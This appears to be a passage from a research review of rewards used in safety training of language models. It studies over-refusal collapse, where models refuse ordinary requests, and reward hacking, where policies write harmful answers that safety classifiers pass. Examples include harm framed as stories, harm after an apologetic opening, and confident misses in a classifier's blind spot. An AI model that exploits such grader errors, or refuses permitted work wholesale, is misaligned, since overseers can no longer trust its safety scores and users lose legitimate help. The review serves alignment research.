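| Direct | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Thinking | Before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Thinking | Classifier only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

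When the classifier was the only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything in the test. Letting it reason before answering made little difference.

The 96.6 per cent refusal rate shouldn't be read as an over-refusal rate, because the team doesn't specify whether it covers the test set's 2,000 harmful prompts, its 210 benign ones, or both. It can't cover the benign prompts alone if each was scored once, since 202 refusals out of 210 would be 96.2 per cent and 203 would be 96.7. The same is true of the 5.3 per cent figure.

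If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. Even if it refused every harmful prompt, it must also have refused at least 134 of the 210 benign ones, or nearly two thirds. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal at all.

The model seems to have learned to refuse whatever resembled its training prompts while still answering ordinary questions. Its Arena-Hard win rate for direct answers fell only from 9.5 to 8.5 per cent, whereas a model that refused everything would win almost nothing. Its score on a mathematics test rose slightly, from 19.1 to 19.5.

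#### What the hybrid reward pays for

Suppose WorldPM gives these invented scores: 4 for a useful safe answer, −2 for a polite refusal and 6 for a detailed harmful answer. The useful answer keeps its score of 4. The refusal gets min(−5, −2) = −5, and the harmful answer gets min(−10, 6) = −10, however helpful it was. A refusal whose reasoning contains unsafe material also falls under the first rule, so it can't score above −10.

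With these rewards, the break-even chance $q^*$ is (−5 + 10)/(4 + 10), or about 36 per cent. The policy gains from attempting an answer even if nearly two thirds of its attempts are harmful, whereas under the classifier-only reward it needed to be safe every time. If the developer lowered the ceiling for unsafe answers from −10 to −50, the break-even point would rise to 83 per cent. Developers should therefore set the two penalties according to how much risk they want the policy to accept.

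The hybrid reward can also be higher for a refusal than for a safe but poor answer. If WorldPM scored a confused, harmless answer at −7, that answer would earn −7, while a refusal would earn −5. How often this happens depends on the range of WorldPM's scores.

The results fit this arithmetic. WildGuard rated 98.1 per cent of direct answers safe after hybrid training, although the model refused only 5.3 per cent of the time. The model must have learned to respond to most harmful prompts with something harmless, such as a warning or a legal alternative. But Qwen3-235B found that unsafe answers rose from 0.3 per cent under the classifier-only reward to 13.5 per cent under the hybrid one. The two graders nearly agree when the model refuses but differ by more than 11 points when it tries to help. Safe-looking help with a harmful request is harder to judge, so it is uncertain how much safety the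 model loses by avoiding refusals.

That downside may come partly from how the rewards treat "controversial" answers. The classifier-only reward counts them as not safe. The hybrid formula tests whether an answer is unsafe, but the team doesn't specify whether "unsafe" includes controversial answers. If it doesn't, the hybrid run also had a more lenient safety standard.

The hybrid reward can take many values, but its safety component is still a yes-or-no verdict. The fall in refusals must therefore come from the refusal penalty, the helpfulness score or both, rather than from finer grading of safety. The team ran no experiment that separates the two. In thinking mode, the hybrid reward also lowered the score on GPQA, a test of expert scientific knowledge, from 55.9 to 51.2 per cent, while the classifier-only reward lowered it to 53.1.

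### A continuous reward that still collapsed

Many deployed chatbots sit behind a filter that blocks answers its classifier labels unsafe. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) present Boundary Guidance, a method for training a model for use with such a filter. They argue that answers near the filter's threshold are the least valuable.

Let $t$ be the probability that an answer is unsafe and $\tau$ the threshold at which the filter blocks it. If the filter shows the answer, the user gains some benefit $u$, and society loses 1 if the answer was in fact unsafe. If the filter blocks the answer, the user loses $\lambda$ if it was in fact safe. The expected value is then

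$$V(t) = \begin{cases} u - t & t < \tau \\ -(1-t)\lambda & t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

With $u$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1 and the threshold at 0.5, an answer with $t = 0.05$ is worth 0.95 and one with $t = 0.45$ is worth 0.55. Just above the threshold, at $t = 0.55$, the value drops to −0.45 because the filter has probably blocked something the user could have had safely. At $t = 0.95$ it rises to −0.05 because blocking such an answer loses almost nothing. A model that avoids the threshold makes filtering easier, whether its answers fall above or below it.

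The argument assumes that all answers are equally useful. A refusal breaks that assumption, since its $t$ is close to zero and so is its benefit to the user. Ball and Haupt accordingly include a helpfulness score in their main reward. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, they left the helpfulness score out and trained with

$$R' = -\min(t,\, 1-t)$$

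This reward is continuous, with a maximum of 0 when the classifier is certain either way and a minimum of −0.5 at the threshold. The classifier was Llama Guard 2, and the policies were four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained using GRPO with a KL penalty. GPT-4.1 then rated the answers that passed the filter for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3. A bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness.

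| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The smallest model came to refuse nearly everything. (The paper's running text attributes this to the 7B model, but the results table and the discussion of "the small model" point to the 0.5B one.) Its reward was continuous, with no threshold forcing scores to 0 or 1, but that alone could not prevent the collapse, because a refusal with $t = 0.01$ still scores higher than useful advice with $t = 0.07$.

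Ball and Haupt suggest that the small model lacked the capacity to optimise the reward in any other way. That fits the break-even argument, because a weak model's attempts fail more often, so it gains more reward by refusing. Before training, the filter blocked 178 answers from the 0.5B model, which later collapsed, compared with 88 from the 7B, 55 from Gemma and 33 from the 14B.

Judging by their scores, the larger models clearly kept answering ordinary requests, but they may still have refused most of the risky ones. Ball and Haupt weight the test categories by their share of the training prompts, so benign requests count for 38 per cent and jailbreaks and harmful questions for 62 per cent. A refusal that also teaches the user something about safety scores 2. A model that answered every benign request perfectly and gave such a refusal to every other prompt would average 2.76, almost exactly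 what the 7B model scored.

With the full Boundary Guidance reward, the 0.5B model's helpfulness rose from 2.13 to 2.26 instead of collapsing. The helpfulness score may not be the only reason, because the full reward differs from the ablation in another way. As printed, it is $u + t$ at or above the threshold and $u - t$ below it, so an answer with $t = 0.95$ earns a full point more than an equally useful one with $t = 0.05$. If the training code follows that formula, refusal wasn't the best strategy under the full reward even without counting usefulness, and comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the helpfulness score.

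### Benign prompts help only if answering them pays

Mixing ordinary requests in with the harmful training prompts has little effect if the reward still measures only safety. A refusal to write a birthday poem is safe, so it earns as much under $R'$ as the poem would. The 0.5B model collapsed even though 3,000 of its 7,880 training prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions.

Benign prompts can discourage refusal if the developer scores the answers for helpfulness, as DeepSeek-AI did with its helpfulness prompts when training DeepSeek-R1. But if every training prompt is either plainly harmful or plainly innocent, the policy can still refuse anything that sounds risky without losing reward. Adding borderline prompts, which sound risky but have a safe answer, and scoring them for helpfulness too makes those refusals lose reward.

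Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with borderline prompts from OR-Bench. The models learn when to call a tool that retrieves written safety rules, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. On a harmful prompt, any safe response earns 1.5. On a borderline prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 and answering adds 1.0, so a refusal earns 0.5, an unsafe answer 1.0 and a safe answer 1.5. Answering a borderline prompt therefore always earns more than refusing it, even when the answer is unsafe.

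After the imitation stage, Qwen3-8B refused 43.8 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 12.4 per cent of XSTest prompts. Reinforcement learning reduced these rates to 5.2 and 5.6 per cent, while average safety rose from 97.2 to 99.0 per cent. Compared with the original model, refusals fell from 15.1 to 5.2 per cent on OR-Bench-Hard but rose from 3.2 to 5.6 per cent on XSTest. The borderline training prompts came from OR-Bench and not XSTest, so some of the improvement probably reflects familiarity with one style of question. Qwen3Guard both supplied the reward and judged the results, so the safety figures are less independent than the Qwen Team's.

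A KL penalty also helps prevent collapse into refusal, because it pulls the policy towards the original model, which still answers questions. But on harmful prompts, it pulls the policy back towards the original model's harmful answers. Beacon, the method of Chen and colleagues, avoids this by applying the penalty only to benign prompts.

### Competing rewards

Models often refuse because they misjudge what the user wants, and a model that reasons before answering could in principle work this out. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) found that this seldom happens. In the models they tested, the reasoning was mostly safe from the start, and when it did turn harmful, the final answer tended to be harmful too. They propose rewarding the model for exploring a harmful interpretation in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer.

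On a harmful prompt, the reward for the reasoning is its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its own harmfulness score. Both scores are continuous and come from OpenAI's moderation service. Half of the training prompts are harmless, and a tenth of those come from OR-Bench. On a harmless prompt, the reward for the answer is the average of a helpfulness score and a judge's score for not refusing.

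Adding the two rewards on harmful prompts into one number for the whole text worked poorly. Answer safety soon reached its maximum, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful after that. This spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. Kim and Kumar then gave the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens separate advantages, which kept the reasoning from becoming steadily more harmful. This is one practical way to handle the credit assignment problem.

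The experiments tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model against two kinds of automated jailbreak and on three sets of borderline prompts, including XSTest. The main score combines the share of attacks the model resisted with the share of borderline prompts it didn't refuse. The version with separate advantages scored 0.930, the version with one combined reward scored 0.910, and a version rewarded on harmful prompts only for the safety of its answer scored 0.892. All three used the same starting model, data and reward models, and each score is the average of four training runs, so this comparison is cleaner than most in this area.

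The headline figure is a quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(s^2 + c^2)/2}$, where $s$ is the defence rate and $c$ is the compliance rate. A model that resisted every attack and refused every borderline prompt would still score 0.71, so differences of 0.02 to 0.04 take up a larger part of the useful range than they would on a scale starting at 0.

Competing rewards improved on a baseline that already worked. The baseline's score of 0.892 is perhaps the more important result, because it shows that rewarding only answer safety on harmful prompts need not lead to collapse when half of the training prompts are harmless and refusing them lowers the reward.

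The method also conflicts with the practice of the Qwen Team and DeepSeek-AI, who train against harmful content in the reasoning. Kim and Kumar deliberately train for such content, and in one of their example traces the model works through a blackmail scheme before declining to help. But when an attacker inserted harmful reasoning at the start of the output, their model's final answers scored 0.815 for safety on one test set, compared with 0.769 for the answer-safety baseline.

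### A binary signal that worked

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved safety with a very simple reward and mostly avoided over-refusal. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or benign, and a simple program, rather than a safety classifier, searches the final answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The model gets a bonus for refusing a harmful prompt and an equal penalty for refusing a benign one. An answer that doesn't refuse gets neither.

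A safety classifier's verdict lacks this sign change. With the sign change, refusing everything gains reward on half of the prompts and loses it on the other half, so it is no longer an optimum, and the policy has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

The full method also gives the model a small reward for putting its safety reasoning and its answer in the right format. On benign prompts, a helpfulness reward model adds a bonus for answers that score above the group's average. The training data combined 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 ordinary prompts and XSTest. Because the model had trained on XSTest, Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on CoCoNot, a benchmark that includes harmless requests resembling ones a model should decline.

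| Model | Successful PAIR jailbreaks before | After | Harmless CoCoNot requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.7% | 4.6% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8% | 0.6% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.4% | 0.2% | 96.3% | 93.1% |

PAIR is an automated attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the attack succeeds. Safety improved greatly on all three models. Both 3B models also refused fewer harmless requests, while the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 3.7 to 6.9 per cent. That is still lower than the 12.7 per cent after fine-tuning the same model on stock refusals.

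Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the binary signal by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model without prior instruction tuning, with the refusal and format rewards but no helpfulness score. Over-refusal kept falling as training went on. In a separate ablation, removing the helpfulness score mainly hurt the model's general abilities. The two-way refusal signal seems enough to teach a model when to refuse, while the helpfulness score maintains the quality of its answers.

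This approach requires someone to label every prompt correctly in advance, and borderline prompts are the hardest to label. The reward also leaves little room for careful partial help. On a prompt labelled harmful, a response that explains the risks and suggests a safe alternative earns the refusal bonus only if it contains one of the stock phrases. AlphaAlign therefore deliberately trains a binary policy, whereas the Qwen Team's hybrid reward penalises refusals even of plainly harmful requests.

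Prompt labels can do harm if the reward uses them badly. In another ablation, Ball and Haupt rewarded answers to unsafe prompts for being more blatantly unsafe, hoping the filter would catch them. This trained the model not to refuse unsafe prompts, even though refusal was the right response. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's answers, up from 33, but enough harmful ones still got through to raise the model's harmfulness score from 0.14 to 0.27. Its helpfulness score fell from 2.77 to 2.52.

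## How models exploit a classifier's errors, and what binary scoring changes

If the classifier mistakenly labels a harmful answer "safe", GRPO reinforces it just as it would a correctly labelled refusal or good answer. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without producing the behaviour the developer wanted to encourage.

This can happen even if the policy has no information about the classifier. Suppose that 5 per cent of its answers to a prompt are safe, 5 per cent are harmful but pass the classifier, and 90 per cent are rejected. If training removes the rejected answers and keeps the other two kinds in the same proportion, half of the remaining answers will be harmful, and all of them will earn full reward. On an easier prompt, where 80 per cent of answers are safe, 1 per cent are harmful but pass, and 19 per cent are rejected, the same process leaves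 only about 1.2 per cent harmful. Classifier errors therefore do the most damage on prompts where the policy performs worst before training.

### Apologies and storytelling

A classifier learns from labelled examples to use whatever features separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse, so apologies appear mostly in safe answers. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, and 80 per cent of the safe ones contain an apology but only 5 per cent of the unsafe ones do. An answer with an apology is then safe 94 per cent of the time. A classifier that relied on this cue alone would look accurate on similar data, but it would also give a harmful answer that opened with an apology a 0.94 probability of being safe. Real classifiers use more than the opening line, but such cues still affect their scores.

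Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how an apology affects 11 general-purpose language models acting as safety judges. They asked each judge to compare an answer with the same answer preceded by an apology and say which was safer. The correct response is a tie. On a scale from −100 (always preferring the original) to 100 (always preferring the apology), GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and the larger Llama 3 model 66. Command R Plus scored −2, close to the ideal score of 0, while the smaller Command R scored −49, which means it tended to prefer the original.

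The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by at most 15 percentage points, although the shift exceeded 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. These figures don't apply directly to a classifier used as a reward, which usually scores one answer at a time instead of choosing between two. But the artificial test resembles a GRPO group of nearly identical answers, where a minor cue can decide which answer the update reinforces.

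Safety classifiers that score single answers have similar weaknesses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe answers as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that each classifier passed as safe.

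| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each harmful answer counts for 2 points, so small differences aren't meaningful. But the HarmBench classifier missed 18 harmful answers when they were written as stories, compared with 6 in the original style. The HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard also flagged fewer of the safe answers in story form, so the style seems to push their verdicts towards "safe" whatever the content. Llama Guard 3's verdicts shifted slightly towards "unsafe".

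WildGuard was the most accurate of the four classifiers on the original answers. But when Eiras and colleagues edited the answers to mislead the classifiers, WildGuard labeled all 50 harmful ones as safe in the worst case. Its accuracy on ordinary text did not predict this failure. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly found that judges that agreed more closely with human labels weren't reliably more resistant to surface cues.

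Giving the judge better instructions may do little to correct such errors. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found them broadly unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had already learned.

### From toxicity filters to over-optimisation

The problem is older than GRPO. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used toxicity classifiers, without reinforcement learning, to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less offensive. They removed toxic documents from the training data, rejected toxic outputs and steered the model as it generated text. For toxic prompts, they measured the chance that Perspective API, a widely used classifier, would rate at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. Strict filtering of both the training data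 and the outputs reduced that chance from 87 to 8 per cent.

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so the improvement was real. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were harmless according to the raters. For the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30 per cent of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text in general, especially text about women or ethnic minorities and tweets in African-American English.

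These errors are false alarms, in which the classifier flags harmless text. It can also make the opposite error and pass harmful text. A developer who selects text with a classifier risks training the model to produce less of the harmless text it wrongly flags and to keep producing the harmful text it passes. Welbl and colleagues couldn't tell whether lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity more or only worsen the side effects.

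A year later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a learned reward and the true objective come apart. They called it over-optimisation when more optimisation of the learned reward harms the true objective. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model took their place and supplied the labels for training the learned one. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

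$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. At twice that distance about 61 per cent of the gain is left, and at 2.7 times the distance nothing is left, although the learned reward may still be going up. A KL penalty helps by keeping $d$ small. It doesn't show the developer where the peak is, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

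The same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Gao and colleagues' reward models gave continuous scores, so over-optimisation doesn't require a binary reward.

### Graded scores that policies still exploited

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) offers a more direct test. The task was school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A judge model received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the solution being right. Wang calibrated this probability on samples from the starting policies, then trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. The table gives results on held-out problems for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps.

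| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In many cases the policy had learned to write fluent wrong solutions. One example gets only the final addition wrong, and the largest judge in the table gave it a score of 0.82.

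Calibration on the starting samples didn't prevent this, because calibration depends on the texts being scored as well as the classifier. Of the answers a judge scores at 0.8, about 80 per cent may be correct at the start, but far fewer after training has selected for high scores. The judge's initial ability to separate right from wrong answers mattered more. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judges that were better at this were generally exploited less.

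A five-point scale didn't prevent exploitation either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training against a small judge that rated solutions from 1 to 5 and had access to the true answer. Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. Adding a KL penalty or limiting the size of the gradients controlled the exploitation.

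All of these are small models doing mathematics, and Wang ran no binary version for comparison. But the results show that a probability or a rating scale is not enough by itself to make a judge safe to train against.

### Which error a policy finds

A test on fixed texts measures how often the classifier passes each kind of harmful answer. What happens in training also depends on how often the policy writes that kind of answer, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a quantity they call exposure:

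$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain a given pattern, and FPR is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Take two invented patterns and 256 answers per step. The first pattern appears in 1 per cent of answers and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, so it is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. The second appears in 5 per cent of answers and is accepted 20 per cent of the time, so it is rewarded about 2.6 times per step. The policy is therefore more likely to exploit the second pattern, although an audit that measured only the judge's error rates would rank the first as the bigger problem.

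Lyu and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems and judges that accept or reject an answer. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest error rate was first in only 6, and the most frequent pattern in only 2. A judge that scored 97.9 per cent on a fixed test was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a judge that scored 93.3 per cent was exploited in only one of three.

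Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, so an accepted exploit on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one. The same would apply to harmful prompts that a policy almost never answers safely.

One reason for caution is that the original policy almost never wrote the patterns the study tracked (19 cases in 174,760 answers). Lyu and colleagues had to add these patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data first, and they saw no exploitation in the runs without this step. In safety training, this step is hardly needed for refusals and apologies, because most chat models already produce them very often.

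### Confident misses

*Jev-as-a-Reward*, the comparison described earlier, examines these questions in safety training. Lee, Moon and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models using either the safety classifier Jev's probability or its 0/1 verdict as the reward. The two rewards differed only on the harmful prompts, which made up 40 per cent of the training set. On the borderline and ordinary prompts, both versions used Jev's continuous estimate that the answer wasn't a refusal.

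A confident miss is a harmful answer that the classifier, Jev, labels safe with at least 0.93 confidence, which means it assigns at most a 7 per cent probability of harm. Lee, Moon and colleagues set this threshold before training, using 100 calibration examples. They chose the lowest confidence level at or above which at least 95 per cent of Jev's verdicts were right.

On a fixed test set with human labels, Jev confidently classified 30 of 267 harmful answers (11 per cent) as safe, and never confidently classified a safe answer as harmful. Jev could still be well calibrated, because it was confident about roughly 1,300 answers and the 30 errors are only 2.3 per cent of those. That percentage is low because most answers in the set were safe, but training on harmful prompts can concentrate on the harmful answers that Jev classifies as safe.

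Simple surface cues also had little effect on Jev's verdicts. Adding an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to 801 harmful answers changed at most 1.7 per cent of its "harmful" verdicts, and none of the confident ones. But all of these texts were fixed, so the policy could not adapt to the classifier.

### Harm that shrinks into the blind spot, and harm that grows there

To follow what happened in training, Lee, Moon and colleagues had two other models label the rollouts. Neither contributed to the reward. The main reference judge was Qwen3Guard, which scored all 76,800 answers in each run, and the second was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The passed-harm rate is the share of all answers to harmful prompts that are confident misses according to a reference judge. It is the product of two other numbers:

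$$\text{passed-harm rate} = \text{harmful share of answers} \times \text{share of harm confidently passed}$$

If 10 per cent of the answers are harmful and Jev confidently passes 14 per cent of those, the passed-harm rate is 1.4 per cent. Suppose training reduces the harmful answers to 3 per cent, and Jev confidently passes 18 per cent of those. Jev now misses a larger share of the harmful answers, but the passed-harm rate has fallen to about 0.5 per cent. Lee, Moon and colleagues call this pattern concentration. They call it escape when the passed-harm rate itself rises, because more harm then goes undetected than before.

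The following percentages are for Llama under the main settings, with Qwen3Guard as the reference. They compare the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299.

| Reward | Run | Harmful share of answers | Share of harm confidently passed | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability | 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Binary | 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
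| Binary | 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

The passed-harm rate fell in both probability runs and rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two binary runs. Lee, Moon and colleagues trained 11 policies on Jev's probability in total, including runs on Qwen, with other training settings, and with an added helpfulness score. The passed-harm rate fell in all 11, significantly in seven. Measured with gpt-oss, it fell in 10 of the 11.

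The middle columns show that the share of harm in the blind spot rose under both rewards and ended at similar levels, slightly higher under the probability reward in the second pair of runs. Total harm differed far more. At the end, 3 to 4 per cent of answers were harmful under the probability reward, compared with 12 to 17 per cent under the binary one. Most of the gap in passed harm exists because the binary reward removed less harm of every kind, rather than because a larger share escaped into the blind spot, as one would expect if the binary reward left most groups without a training signal.

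Still, weak learning can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave the passed-harm rate roughly unchanged. In the first binary run, harm outside the blind spot fell from 14.7 to 12.6 per cent of answers, while harm inside it grew. In the second run, harm outside the blind spot fell from 17.5 to 8.7 per cent, and harm inside it also grew.

### Why a threshold might make this worse

In theory, binary scoring could either increase or reduce this exploitation. A probability reward is highest when the classifier is most confident that an answer is safe, so it could push the model toward harmful answers that the classifier misjudges with greater confidence. A binary reward doesn't create this incentive, because an answer that barely passes the threshold already gets the full reward.

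But a binary reward also can't distinguish a confident miss from a refusal. Suppose a group contains seven refusals that score 0.99 and one confident miss that scores 0.95. Under a binary reward, all eight get 1, so the group doesn't affect the update. Under the probability reward, the miss gets an advantage of −2.65, so GRPO suppresses it strongly even though the classifier labels it safe. This works as long as the classifier scores its misses slightly lower than real refusals. If the miss scored 0.995, GRPO would reinforce it just as strongly.

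The falling passed-harm rates under Jev's probability fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the policy learns to refuse the harmful requests that Jev catches and this generalizes to the ones Jev misses. Lee, Moon and colleagues didn't report how Jev scored confident misses compared with refusals in the same group. That comparison would help distinguish the two explanations.

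Under binary scoring, a harmful answer receives the full reward if the classifier puts its probability of harm below 50 per cent. The passed-harm rate counts only harmful answers scored at 7 per cent or below, so it leaves out some of those that a binary reward reinforces.

### Does the damage show on HarmBench?

On 300 HarmBench requests, Llama's attack success rate was 0.287 before training. The table shows how it changed at the three checkpoints.

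| Reward | Run | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Probability | 2 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.153 |
| Binary | 1 | 0.307 | 0.230 | 0.163 |
| Binary | 2 | 0.183 | 0.070 | 0.167 |

The probability reward did better at every checkpoint in both pairs, but the final difference in the second pair was only four requests out of 300. Both binary runs finished well below the untrained model. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would have accepted the binary reward without noticing the rise in passed harm.

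Single checkpoints are unreliable in this study because the attack success rate can change a lot within 100 steps. In a run that used gpt-4o-mini's binary verdict as its reward, the rate fell from 0.730 at step 100 to 0.017 at step 200. In the second probability run, it rose from 0.013 to 0.153 in the last 100 steps.

Adding a helpfulness score for benign prompts affected Llama at least as visibly as grading did. With Jev's probability and this score together, the final attack success rates were 0.017 and 0.033. The trained model's answers also won 59 and 53 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, up from 23 and 34 per cent with the probability reward alone. Anyone comparing a plain binary reward with this combined reward would therefore attribute gains from the helpfulness score to grading. On Qwen, helpfulness rose in both runs, but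 the attack success rate fell in one and rose in the other.

### How strong the case against binary scoring is

The paired runs shared their random seeds and differed only in the reward on harmful prompts, so the form of that reward is the most likely reason for the gap between them. But Lee, Moon and colleagues tried Jev's binary verdict on one model with two seeds, and their runs vary so much that two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule.

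The closest thing to a test on Qwen suggests the opposite. It used a binary verdict from gpt-4o-mini as the reward, and the passed-harm rate fell slightly in both runs even though most groups carried no signal. The same reward on Llama raised the rate in both runs, though not significantly. Binary scoring may therefore be harmful only with certain combinations of model and judge.

The increase in the binary runs is statistically significant when measured by Qwen3Guard across all harmful prompts. When Lee, Moon and colleagues split the prompts by subject after the experiment, they found a significant increase only on medical and mental-health prompts, where the rate rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points. On the rest it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points. The effect was not necessarily confined to health, because health prompts were only a tenth of the harmful prompts and account for roughly a third of the overall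 increase. The other two thirds came from the remaining prompts, where the increase could more easily be due to chance.

The second reference judge, gpt-oss, gives weaker support. Under its labels, the overall passed-harm rate also rose in the binary runs, by about 0.6 and 0.7 points. But there was no significant change on the health prompts, where the result from Qwen3Guard looked strongest.

Human labels raise a more basic doubt about the size of the effect. Two annotators read 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two probability runs. Jev had confidently passed 60 answers that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial, and the final human label was "harmful" for only eight of them. The passed-harm rate uses only the narrower "unsafe" label, which Qwen3Guard had given to 18 of the 60. The final human label was "harmful" for two of those 18. If that ratio also held in the binary runs,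 an increase of 1.5 points would shrink to less than 0.2 points. Whether it held is unknown, because the audit included no answers from those runs. The ratio could differ there, since a different training reward can shift the policy towards answers that Qwen3Guard mislabels more or less often.

The annotators also often disagreed. They gave the same label to about 85 per cent of the answers both judged, but because most answers were harmless, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If an answer counts as harmful when either annotator labelled it so, the share of harmful answers among the 60 rises from 13 to 33 per cent.

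In these Llama runs, replacing Jev's probability with a 0/1 verdict left more harm in place, and both reference judges and most of the benchmark results show an effect in that direction. The evidence that the verdict also caused the policy to move harm into the blind spot is weaker because it depends much more on Qwen3Guard's labels. A comparison at equal steps also can't show whether the binary reward encourages exploitation or only slows learning. A more direct test would extend the binary runs until they had removed as much harm as the probability runs, then have people label the confident misses in both.

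### Refusing first and then complying

Training on a classifier's probabilities produced one of the study's clearest signs of exploitation. Lee, Moon and colleagues replaced Jev with the open classifier WildGuard and used its probabilities as the reward for training Llama. These runs were the safest of all according to Qwen3Guard, which classified 0.4 and 0.6 per cent of answers as harmful near the end. But the passed-harm rate, as judged by gpt-oss, rose significantly in one run, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent, and rose from 1.18 to 1.54 per cent in the other.

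Most of the answers behind this increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. The opening refusal seems to have influenced both the classifier that gave the reward and the one meant to check it. Similarly, *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that training a defence policy on adversarial prompts alone could teach it to begin every answer with a refusal, even when the prompt was a harmless mathematics problem.

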